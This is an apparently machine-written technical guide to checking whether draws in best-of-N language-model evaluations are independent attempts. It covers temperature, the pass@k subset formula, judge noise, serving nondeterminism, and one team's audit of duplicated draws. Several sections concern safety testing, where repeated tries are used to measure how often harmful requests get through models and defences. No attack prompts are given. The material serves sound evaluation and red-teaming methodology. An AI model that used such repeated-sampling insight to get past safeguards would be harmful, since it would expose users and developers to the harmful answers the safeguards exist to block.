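# How to check that the draws in a best-of-N evaluation are independent attempts

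## What a best-of-N result claims

A best-of-N evaluation gives a language model N tries at each item in a test set and counts the item as a success if any try succeeds. The items may be programming problems, mathematics questions or requests that a model ought to refuse. Capability testers use the measure to learn what a model can do when its user is willing to ask many times. Safety testers use it because someone who wants a harmful answer can also ask many times and needs to succeed only once. The result is the percentage of items counted as successes, reported with N, such as 70% at N = 100.

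One recorded response to an item is called a *draw* because a language model normally produces text by random sampling. Whether a hundred draws amount to a hundred independent attempts depends on how the sampling was done.

### How a model draws a response

A language model takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the model produces a stop token or the response reaches a length limit. Each token becomes part of the input for all later picks, so one different token near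 the start can change the rest of the response.

The softmax function converts the model's raw score for each token into a probability. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula, in which each score z is divided by the temperature T, exponentiated, and then divided by the sum of all the exponentials so that the probabilities add up to one.

p(token) = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens)

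The temperature setting flattens or sharpens these probabilities. If Jurafsky and Martin's four numbers are the probabilities at T = 1, other temperatures change them as follows.

| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| toward 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

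At any temperature above zero, even a very unlikely token keeps some chance.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line one unit long, divided into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities. On a computer, the dart is a number between 0 and 1 from a random number generator. With the pieces in the order of the table and T = 1, a throw of 0.20 lands on "all" and a throw of 0.60 lands on "the".

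A starting number, the *seed*, determines the generator's whole sequence of numbers, even though they look random. The same seed with the same inputs gives the same numbers and therefore the same response, token by token, while a new seed gives new numbers.

*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at each step, without a random draw. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example "I am sleepy. I start a pot of", which greedy decoding always continues with "coffee", while sampling picks "coffee" often but not every time. The softmax formula is undefined at temperature T = 0, where it would divide by zero. But as T shrinks toward zero, all the probability collects on the top token, so setting the temperature to zero amounts to requesting greedy decoding. The seed then has no effect. Apart from serving noise (small numerical differences that hardware and software can introduce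 between runs of the same input), a fixed prompt at temperature zero has exactly one response.

The response from greedy decoding is not necessarily the model's best. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the most probable whole response, let alone a correct one.

### How a judge turns responses into successes

A *judge*, which can be a program, a person or another model, labels each response a success or a failure. For programming problems, the label is fairly unambiguous. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each (small checks that a function returns the right output). They counted a program as correct if it passed the tests, even if it looked nothing like the reference solution. In formal mathematics, the judge can be a proof checker.

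Safety tests rarely have such a clear-cut check, and a classifier or a second language model usually does the labelling. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, also reduce the verdict to 1 or 0. They ran one method of varying prompts against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, with 1,000 tries per harmful request. With one judge, 97.55% of the requests had at least one success; with the other, 87.99% did. A best-of-N figure therefore depends on the judge as well as the model. A lenient judge has N chances per item to mislabel a failure as a success, and one such error is enough for the whole item to count as a success.

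### Coverage at N and the subset formula

The *per-draw success rate* is the share of draws that succeed. For one item, it is a probability p that a tester can only estimate. *Coverage at N* is the share of items with at least one success in N draws. Capability testers call it pass@k, with k in place of N, and safety testers call it the attack success rate at N.

If an item's draws are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Chen and colleagues show three problems that their model solved in a single draw at rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten independent draws would solve the second problem about 84% of the time. A hundred would solve the third about 39% of the time, although a tester who took only one draw would almost certainly have concluded that the model couldn't solve it.

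An item's success rate also depends on the sampling settings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a true/false test that the model answers in one token, with the items' success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, rates above one half become 1 and rates below it become 0. The model now always fails an item it used to get right on 45% of draws, so further draws can't produce a correct answer.

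To measure coverage at 5, a tester could take five draws per item and record whether any succeeded. This is legitimate but wasteful: each item contributes a bare yes or no, and Chen and colleagues warn that the estimate can have high variance. They took more draws than they needed, 200 per problem for values of N up to 100, and made use of all of them. Suppose an item has M stored draws, of which c succeeded. If the order of the draws carries no information, any N of the M might have been the N that a thriftier tester would have taken. The formula gives the share of all those possible subsets that contain at least one success:

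1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N draws out of M, and C(M − c, N) is the number of ways to choose N failed draws. When fewer than N draws failed, C(M − c, N) is 0 and the formula gives 1.

Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, works an example with M = 10, c = 3 and N = 5. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five draws out of ten, C(7, 5) = 21 use only the seven failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The shortcut of estimating the per-draw rate as 3/10 and putting it into the earlier formula gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832.

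The two methods should be compared by their averages over all the sets of ten draws that the tester might have collected, because the tester does not know the item's true rate. The 0.3 is a guess from ten draws, and another ten might have contained one success or five. If the true rate is exactly 0.3, the correct answer is 0.832. The subset formula's 0.917 is then too high for this set of draws, but its average over all sets is 0.832, while the shortcut's is about 0.760. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the subset formula is unbiased and the shortcut's average is too low. The shortcut in effect picks N draws with replacement from the stored ones, so it can pick the same failure twice.

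Feng and colleagues used the shortcut, item by item, as a baseline for predicting coverage at 1,000 draws from 100 draws, over twelve combinations of prompting method, model and judge. It underestimated coverage by 12 percentage points on average and never overestimated it. A good part of the shortfall must come from items with no success in the first 100 draws, for which the shortcut predicts no success however many more draws are made. The subset formula cannot estimate coverage for an N larger than M, the number of stored draws, and scorio, a Python library of evaluation metrics, returns an error if a user asks for one. Going beyond the stored draws takes a statistical model of how success rates vary between items, which Feng and colleagues supply.

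When N = M, the formula no longer averages over subsets, because the only subset is the whole set. Its value is 1 if any draw succeeded and 0 if none did. "Coverage at 100" computed from exactly 100 draws per item therefore counts the items with at least one success. An item that succeeded once contributes as much as one that succeeded 99 times, and a single lucky draw or judge error can change whether an item is counted.

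### From code generation to safety testing

The measure comes from code generation, where a programmer can run several candidate programs and keep the one that works. Chen and colleagues took pass@k from 2019 work by Kulal and colleagues on translating pseudocode into code, and added the subset formula. Their model Codex, trained on public code, solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one draw per problem and 70.2% with 100.

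In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to mathematics, formal proofs and repairs to real software, and called it coverage. They kept the subset formula and took up to 10,000 draws per problem, sampling at a positive temperature so that the draws could differ. On a set of competitive programming problems, coverage for the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one draw to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub, another model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one draw to 56% with 250.

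"Large Language Monkeys" also distinguishes coverage from the ability to tell which draw is correct. On a set of mathematics problems, it reports that coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 draws to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any automatic method tested for choosing a final answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Coverage assumes that someone can recognise a correct draw, as a programmer with a test suite can but a student with 10,000 answers to a word problem can't.

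The assumption that someone can recognize a success is often easier to grant in safety testing, since a person seeking a particular harmful answer can read each response and stop at the first useful one. The arithmetic is the same, but a success is now something the developer hopes never to see. Feng and colleagues define the measure as a logical "or" over N labels per request, so a request counts as a success if at least one of its N responses does. They credit Hughes and colleagues (2024) with showing how steeply the figure climbs with N. They also found that the ranking of methods can change with the number of tries. Of two prompting methods that they ran against GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate on a single try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Per-draw rates averaged over a test set cannot predict such a reversal, because it depends on how the successes are spread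 over the items.

### Independent given the item

The definitions in this literature assume that attempts are independent. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k independent generations is correct. Chen and colleagues' proof that the subset formula is unbiased also assumes independence, because it takes the number of successes on an item to follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of independent tosses of one coin.

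The independence condition applies within an item. As Feng and colleagues state it, each item has its own success rate, and given that rate, the labels of its draws are independent and all have the same chance of being 1. Once you know the item's rate, knowing the seventh draw's label doesn't help you predict the eighth's.

Draws across a whole test set are not independent in this way, and they don't need to be. Items differ in difficulty, so a success on an item of unknown difficulty is evidence that the item is easy and that the next draw on it will succeed too. Miller therefore warns against treating several answers to each item as one pool of independent observations when computing a standard error.

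Pooling draws across items makes the coverage estimate itself wrong, which is worse than a wrong error bar. Suppose a model has a per-draw success rate of 0.5 on one item and 0 on another. With ten draws each, the first item has a 0.999 chance (1 − 0.5^10) of at least one success and the second has none, so true coverage at 10 is 0.50. A tester who pools the draws finds an overall rate of 0.25, computes 1 − 0.75^10, and reports 0.94. This figure is too high because the calculation treats both items as having a success rate of 0.25, even though the model can't solve the second.

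The error keeps this direction whenever rates differ between items and N is more than one. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^N rises steeply at small p and then levels off, so the value at the average rate is higher than the average of the values. (The same bend in the curve makes the item-by-item shortcut run low, since there it acts on the noise in each estimated rate.)

The pooled calculation also overstates coverage on more realistic test sets. Feng and colleagues simulate items whose success rates average about 0.09, with most items hard and a few easy. For that spread, coverage at 100 draws is about 0.74, while the pooled calculation gives more than 0.999. The share of unsolved items would shrink exponentially as N grows if every item had the same rate, but with mixed rates like these it shrinks only as a power of N, because the items still unsolved after many draws are increasingly the hard ones.

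The remedy is to apply the subset formula to each item separately and then average the results. Chen and colleagues do this, and so does scorio. An example in scorio's documentation has two questions with five draws each. Three draws succeeded on the first question and four on the second. At N = 2 the questions score 0.9 and 1, so the coverage is their average, 0.95.

Averaging by item accounts for differences in difficulty, but not for draws on one item that repeat each other. A best-of-N result requires *independent attempts*, which are draws that each have their own fresh randomness. A draw that repeats an earlier attempt is a *copy*, and it adds to M without adding a try. This sense of "independent" is stricter than the one in probability theory, where a constant is independent of everything, so a hundred identical greedy responses could count as independent draws with a rate of 0 or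 1. That reading is consistent, but it describes greedy decoding, for which coverage at 100 equals coverage at 1.

Given M stored labels, c of them successes, the subset formula gives the share of N-draw subsets that contain at least one success. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this share is exact however the draws were produced. It can be read as the chance of success within N tries only if the stored draws were real attempts.

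## Finding what differs from one draw to the next

An auditor can begin checking a best-of-N result by following one item from the test set to its final label, asking at each stage whether anything could make the second draw differ from the first. Randomness can enter through the prompt, the tested model's sampling, a defence that itself samples, or the judge. Randomness in any of the first three can produce a new attempt, but randomness in the judge can't.

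Some parts of an evaluation change from draw to draw, while a tester sets others once for the whole run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, prompt wordings and repeated runs as random, so their noise averages out as more of them are included. It treats the temperature (such as a setting of zero), the model and the scoring method as fixed choices, whose effects remain however many draws the tester takes.

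### The prompt

Testing software builds a prompt from the text of each test item. If it uses a fixed template, every draw for an item sends the model the same prompt. Other software changes the prompt for each draw. *Gacha Decoding* (2026), which compares ways of getting varied responses from a model, covers two such methods: adding an arbitrary string to the prompt, and asking the model to answer as a different persona.

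Random choices can produce new attempts only if they vary between draws on the same item, so the auditor needs to know when the software makes them. If it picks a few worked examples at random for each item and reuses them for every draw, the prompts vary between items but not between the draws on one item.

Each variant of a prompt must also pose the same item. "Hidden Measurement Error" requires all wordings to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. If one wording includes a hint, a success with that wording is a success on an easier item.

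### The tested model's sampling

The number of draws and the randomness of each draw are usually separate settings. vLLM, a program for running language models, has one setting for the number of outputs per prompt and another for the temperature, which defaults to 1.0. It sets no seed by default. The *Task Configuration Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness, a common testing tool, describes a similar split, in which "repeats" sets the number of runs per item and a different field sets the temperature. A tester can therefore raise the repeats from 1 to 100 and forget that the temperature is still zero.

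Top-p also affects how much the draws can differ. It restricts sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is tiny, only the top token remains and decoding is greedy at any temperature. *Gacha Decoding* notes that some commercial models don't let users change the temperature for the reasoning that comes before the answer. The auditor then has to find out which temperature the provider uses.

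Responses can also differ without being independent. One method in *Gacha Decoding* prompts the model for several distinct responses in a single generation. The model writes the fifth response with the first four in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. The formulas for independent draws therefore don't apply to these responses.

### A defence that samples

In safety testing, the system under test often includes a defence as well as a model, and the defence can add randomness. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that uses a second model, at temperature 0.7, to paraphrase each request five times and then takes a majority vote on the responses. Even if the original prompt is fixed and decoding is greedy, the tested model receives new paraphrases on every draw.

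They also tested a defence in which a separate model, run at temperature zero, classifies the request as harmful or not. Apart from serving noise, that model gives the same verdict each time for the same prompt. In another design, the tested model assesses the request and answers it in a single response. The assessment therefore varies with the tested model's sampling, and setting that model's temperature to zero fixes both the assessment and the answer.

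A defence may sample its output and still rarely change its verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) studied a guard model that writes out its reasoning before it classifies a request. Resampling the reasoning five times at a moderate temperature changed only 2.5% of the verdicts on text. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) also found that new reasoning almost never changed the verdict. Both results are averages over test sets, so verdicts on borderline requests may change more often. Still, an auditor who finds a positive temperature in a defence's settings shouldn't assume that the verdict will vary much from draw to draw.

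### Why the judge can't supply an attempt

A judge labels a response that already exists, so labelling it again doesn't give the model another attempt. Suppose a model produces one wrong response, the tester stores a hundred copies of it, and a language-model judge labels each copy separately. If the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly passing the response on each reading, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The item will probably count as a success even though the model made one attempt and failed.

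*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, gives the general formula. With a false-positive rate of ε, an item on which the model never succeeds adds 1 − (1 − ε)^k to coverage at k instead of 0. The paper also offers a stricter statistic that counts an item only if at least two draws pass. In the example above, this would reduce the 63% to about 26%, which is still far too high for a model that failed.

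This arithmetic assumes that the judge's errors on successive readings are unrelated. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) argues that a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once tends to accept it again, and that other judges tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, a judge would always accept the same 1% of wrong responses and always reject the rest. A hundred copies of a wrong response would then all pass or all fail, and only 1% of the failed items would count as successes. For real judges, the figure is probably between 1% and 63%.

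Several studies have measured how much judges vary when the responses stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models which of two responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question disagreed with the majority. The pairs were close in quality and their order changed at random between trials, both of which probably raised the figure. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed on a rerun with identical settings. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

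Best-of-N tests usually need a label for one response, not a choice between two, and "Behind Aggregate Scores" warns that its rate for pairwise choices may not carry over to that task. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) is a closer comparison. Its judge assigned outcome labels at temperature zero, and two reruns agreed on 96.7% and 93.3% of them. A greedy judge can therefore still add noise, though much less than the pairwise results might suggest.

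A classifier used as a defence determines what the user receives, so a different verdict can turn a refusal into an answer. If the same classifier is used as a judge, its label doesn't change the text the user receives. So if two identical responses to an item are labelled differently, the difference comes from the judge.

### Four combinations of prompt and decoding

Unless a defence samples, the prompt and the decoding together determine what the N draws are. The table applies when the software randomly chooses a prompt for each draw in the bottom row and uses separate random numbers for each draw in the right-hand column.

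| | Greedy decoding | Sampled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed prompt** | One attempt and N − 1 copies, apart from serving noise | N independent attempts at the same prompt |
| **Varied prompt** | N independent attempts, with all the randomness in the prompts | N independent attempts, with randomness in both the prompts and the responses |

Some ordinary capability tests draw repeated samples from a fixed prompt with greedy decoding. In NVIDIA's *livecodebench* documentation, which covers its packaged version of a programming benchmark, several code-generation tasks use ten samples per problem at temperature 0.0 and top-p 0.00001. With top-p that low, raising the temperature alone would not make the samples differ. Ten such samples can still give the success rate of the greedy response, but they can't show what a programmer would gain from ten tries.

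*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) measured how much draws vary at temperature zero, using language models to simulate mental-health patients and taking thirty draws from each prompt group. For two of its four models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the thirty draws contained an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 different sets of answers. For another model, GLM-4.7, the study could not distinguish the effect of temperature zero from that of the provider's default settings. An auditor can therefore use a settings file to check what temperature the tester requested, but the provider may not have applied it.

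With a fixed prompt and sampled decoding, the N draws show what happens when a user sends the same text N times. "Large Language Monkeys" took its thousands of draws this way. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often refusal decisions in safety tests changed between runs with different seeds. The mean flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature zero. A seed has no effect at temperature zero, so the changes there must come from something else, such as serving noise or the judge.

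When the prompt varies and decoding is greedy, the model has one response to each prompt, so an item's success rate is the chance that the software picks a prompt whose response succeeds. Two wordings can count as two attempts even if they lead to the same response, because each could have led to a different one. But there can't be more different responses than prompts, so software that chooses among ten personas can produce at most ten different responses to an item, even in a thousand draws.

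*Varied prompt, sampled decoding.* The N draws show what happens when a user rewords the request each time and the model also samples its answer. This can give higher coverage than resending one prompt. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) rephrased programming problems before each draw and compared the results with sampling from the original wording. The best of three rephrasing methods raised coverage at 10 by 6.5% to 13.7% in relative terms, depending on the model. Translating each problem into Chinese and back gave a relative gain of 5.7% for the one model tested.

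Sampling adds variation even when the prompts also vary. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10% and 34% of the variance in its outputs to repeated sampling from the same model and prompt. A tester who compares a fixed prompt with a varied one should therefore use the same decoding settings for both, so that the effect of the prompts isn't mixed with the effect of the sampling.

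A defence that uses random sampling can change where a test belongs in the table. If the defence randomly paraphrases each request, a test with a fixed prompt and greedy decoding behaves like one with varied prompts, because the tested model receives a random paraphrase instead of the fixed prompt.

### How one team found copies in its own results

Zhang and colleagues discovered that part of their safety testing had used a fixed prompt with greedy decoding. They were comparing two ways of preparing prompts, with 100 draws per item. One arm changed the prompt at random for every draw, and the other used a fixed template. The tested model ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed.

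They noticed the problem while preparing a run with more draws, when they first counted the different prompts the fixed-template arm had sent for each item. They found only one, and their stored files showed the same for all 100 items. The other arm had sent 100 different prompts per item. The hundred draws in the fixed-template arm could therefore differ only through serving noise. Here the noise came from continuous batching, in which the serving software groups requests as they arrive so the hardware can process them together.

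The random arm didn't have this defect at temperature zero, because the model got a new prompt on each draw. Using a fixed template means every draw is handled the same way, and temperature zero makes results easier to reproduce, so someone checking the two settings separately could have approved both. The defect appears only when an arm uses both and the tester counts its draws as separate attempts.

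Reading the responses didn't reveal the defect either, because every stored response came from the model and looked normal. A reader who examines responses one at a time can judge whether each is a refusal, an error or a good answer, but identifying a copy requires comparing it with the other draws. Even then, serving noise can change a copy's wording enough to make it look like a fresh attempt. The coverage calculation didn't expose the defect because the subset formula returns a valid percentage for any set of stored labels.

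The team then audited all 95 best-of-N cells in its codebase, where a cell is one combination of tested model, defence and way of preparing prompts. The defect affected 6 of the 18 cells in the round where the team had noticed it, and the corresponding cells in three earlier rounds, one of which had tested models that take images as well as text. It affected no cells in rounds where every method varied the prompt at random.

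The figure of six makes sense if that round had the same design as the 18-cell experiment that replaced it. That experiment combined three models, three defence conditions (one with no defence) and two ways of preparing prompts, so nine cells used the fixed template. In three of those nine, the defence paraphrased requests at a positive temperature, which would have supplied the missing variation and left six cells without it. An auditor who looked only for fixed templates would have flagged three cells too many, and one who looked only for temperature zero would have flagged all 18.

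Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.0 in both arms, re-ran the whole experiment and now recommend routinely counting distinct responses. Their account shows that people can miss the defect through several rounds of work, even with the prompts, settings and responses on file, until someone counts the prompts. It covers only one team's codebase, so it can't show how common the defect is elsewhere.

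## Why temperature zero does not always give identical responses

Zhang and colleagues sent each prompt a hundred times with greedy decoding and a fixed seed, and serving noise could still make some responses differ. With greedy decoding, the text can change only if the tokens' scores change. The scores change because computers round the results of additions, and the rounding can depend on what else the server is processing.

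### From a rounding error to a different response

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

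A token's score comes from a very large number of sums, and rounding can make each sum depend on the order of addition. Usually the top token leads by so much that rounding doesn't matter, but it can decide a near-tie. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the score for "Queens" is the sum of 1.00 and four contributions of 0.004. If the computer adds the contributions to 1.00 one at a time, each is rounded away and the score stays at 1.00. If it adds the contributions together first, they make 0.016, and the score rounds to 1.02. The score for "New" is 1.01 in either case, so "New" ranks higher with the first order and "Queens" with the second.

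| Order of addition | Score for "Queens" | Score for "New" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 first, then each 0.004 in turn | 1.00 | 1.01 | "New" |
| The four 0.004s first, then 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.01 | "Queens" |

From that token on, the two responses can differ.

Yuan and colleagues show a case in which the same model, given the same text, picked different words under greedy decoding on two hardware setups. On one, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the raw scores, which is a single rounding step in BF16 for scores between 16 and 32.

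Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how close the top two tokens' scores must be for rounding to change which one is chosen. They ran a small model on 100 mathematics problems in BF16 and again in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, and the two responses diverged on 59 problems. Where they diverged, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the scores were exactly tied. In matched cases where the responses agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. Repeated runs within one format were identical, so the experiment shows which tokens are vulnerable to rounding but doesn't measure how often repeated draws differ.

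A graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations at once, but the operations that compute a model's scores almost never add up the results in the order they finish. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same answer each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) therefore rejects the common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, that the order of addition changes between two runs on the same machine because the GPU adds results as they finish.

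According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. In a large batch, each GPU core has enough work to do whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split one long sum between several cores and then add their partial totals. The split changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would produce the same output every time, but users can't see or control how many other requests arrive, so to them the output seems to vary at random.

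Other serving shortcuts have a similar effect. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) explains that servers choose between several routines for the same calculation depending on the batch, and that these routines can round differently. Reusing stored work from an earlier prompt can also change how numbers are grouped when they are added.

### How much the responses vary

Thinking Machines Lab had Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, respond to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with each response 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 distinct responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct responses, so most of the others diverged later.

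The lab then replaced the batch-dependent operations with *batch-invariant* versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence for the proposed cause, although it comes from one prompt. The experiment also didn't measure whether a judge would have labeled any of the 80 versions differently. Two responses that split at token 103 can look like separate attempts for the next 900 tokens even if they make the same points.

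Xin and colleagues ran two models at temperature zero on 1,319 school mathematics problems, once at each of three levels of server load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text of the response changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. Counting a problem as solved if any of the three runs solved it could therefore raise Qwen's score by at most 2.5 percentage points over a single run, and Llama's by at most 1.2 points.

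Rounding errors are more likely to change a response when the model writes out long reasoning. If one token in 10,000 flipped, a 100-token response would be unchanged 99% of the time, but a 10,000-token response only 37% of the time. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They allowed the two reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens per response. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, or nearly three problems. In FP32 it was zero. For the two models that don't write out long reasoning, the BF16 standard deviations were below 2 points.

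With the same DeepSeek model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of responses diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. These figures compare responses across different setups, so they show what can happen when another tester repeats an evaluation on other hardware. Repeated draws on one fixed setup would probably vary less.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. For each task, they recorded how often all ten responses had identical text and how often all ten gave the same answer. GPT-4o's results on two of the tasks, with worked examples in the prompt, show how much agreement between runs depends on the task.

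| Task | Identical text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy of one run | Correct in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50% | 69% | 88% |

The last column is coverage at 10. On the 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o was right every time on 44, never right on 12, and sometimes right on the other 44. Coverage over ten runs at temperature zero was therefore 88%, 19 points higher than the accuracy of a typical single run. Some of this gain may come from lucky guesses, since each question had only four options. Some may also come from the answer-extraction software, which Atil and colleagues say relied on many hard-coded rules.

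Atil and colleagues couldn't inspect the hosted servers, so they could only speculate about the cause. When they ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the usual serving optimizations, its results were deterministic. This is consistent with batching as the cause. It also means a tester may get a hundred identical responses from a private server even if a hosted service gives some variation.

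### Deterministic serving and what hosted services promise

Testers who run their own models can now switch off most of this noise. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes an optional mode, still in beta, that makes output independent of batch size and request order. It runs on recent NVIDIA hardware and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the documentation lists the tested models. vLLM's *Reproducibility* promises repeatable output only on the same hardware and vLLM version, and for an online server only with batch invariance switched on. Earlier vLLM documentation ruled out reproducible output from an online server.

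SGLang, another serving program, has a similar mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced it as an extension of Thinking Machines Lab's work. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode is off by default and also covers sampling above temperature zero if the user supplies seeds.

Suzuki (2026) tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, holding everything else constant. He sent each of 70 prompts to an open-weight model five times, using eight senders at once. With batch invariance off, the text varied on 58 prompts and the model's verdict varied on five. With it on, neither varied, but the run took 18% longer.

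Other measurements show larger slowdowns. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. Xin and colleagues found that each output token took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as normal in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's, depending on the workload. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant operations cut a server's output per second by up to 74%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens a second, and adding one request that needed determinism cut its total output to about 415. These last three papers each propose a faster alternative, so their tests may concentrate on workloads where the standard modes do badly.

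Higher precision is another way to reduce the noise, but Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 doubles both memory use and running time.

A deterministic mode is a useful check in a best-of-N evaluation. If responses still differ at temperature zero with the mode on, the difference must come from something else, such as a prompt that the tester thought was fixed. The mode doesn't make the draws independent. With a fixed prompt and greedy decoding, it makes nearly identical responses exactly identical.

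Users of hosted services have no such switch. *GYROval* (2026) reports that hosted services currently do not guarantee deterministic output, and quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic". *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that Google described its output as "mostly" deterministic and that OpenAI recommended setting a seed to reduce the variation further.

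Many current services don't apply temperature zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's service returned an error for a request to use temperature zero with a reasoning model, while the same request succeeded through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other providers. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. Varied responses from such a model may come from ordinary sampling at a temperature the provider chose, so they can be independent attempts.

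In October 2026, Suzuki surveyed commercial services by testing seven models through two routes each, for a total of 14 deployments. Eight rejected temperature zero, and four, all from Google, accepted it but ignored it, according to Google's documentation. Only the two Claude Haiku 4.5 deployments ran at temperature zero without reasoning. Over five runs on one day, the model's output varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service and on 2 of 70 through Amazon's. The verdict changed on four prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's.

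How much responses vary also depends on the model. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each prompt ten times at temperature zero to two Claude models. The rate of exact matches was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Whether serving noise supplies real attempts

There is a reasonable case for counting draws that differ only through serving noise, because someone who sends the same request to the same service ten times also encounters that noise. *Wrong and More Confident* takes a similar view when measuring consistency. It argues that if the answers vary, the model has not committed to a single one, whether the variation comes from sampling or from the provider's systems. Atil and colleagues' results also support counting these draws, since someone who could recognise a correct answer to a college mathematics question would have gained a lot by asking GPT-4o ten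 times.

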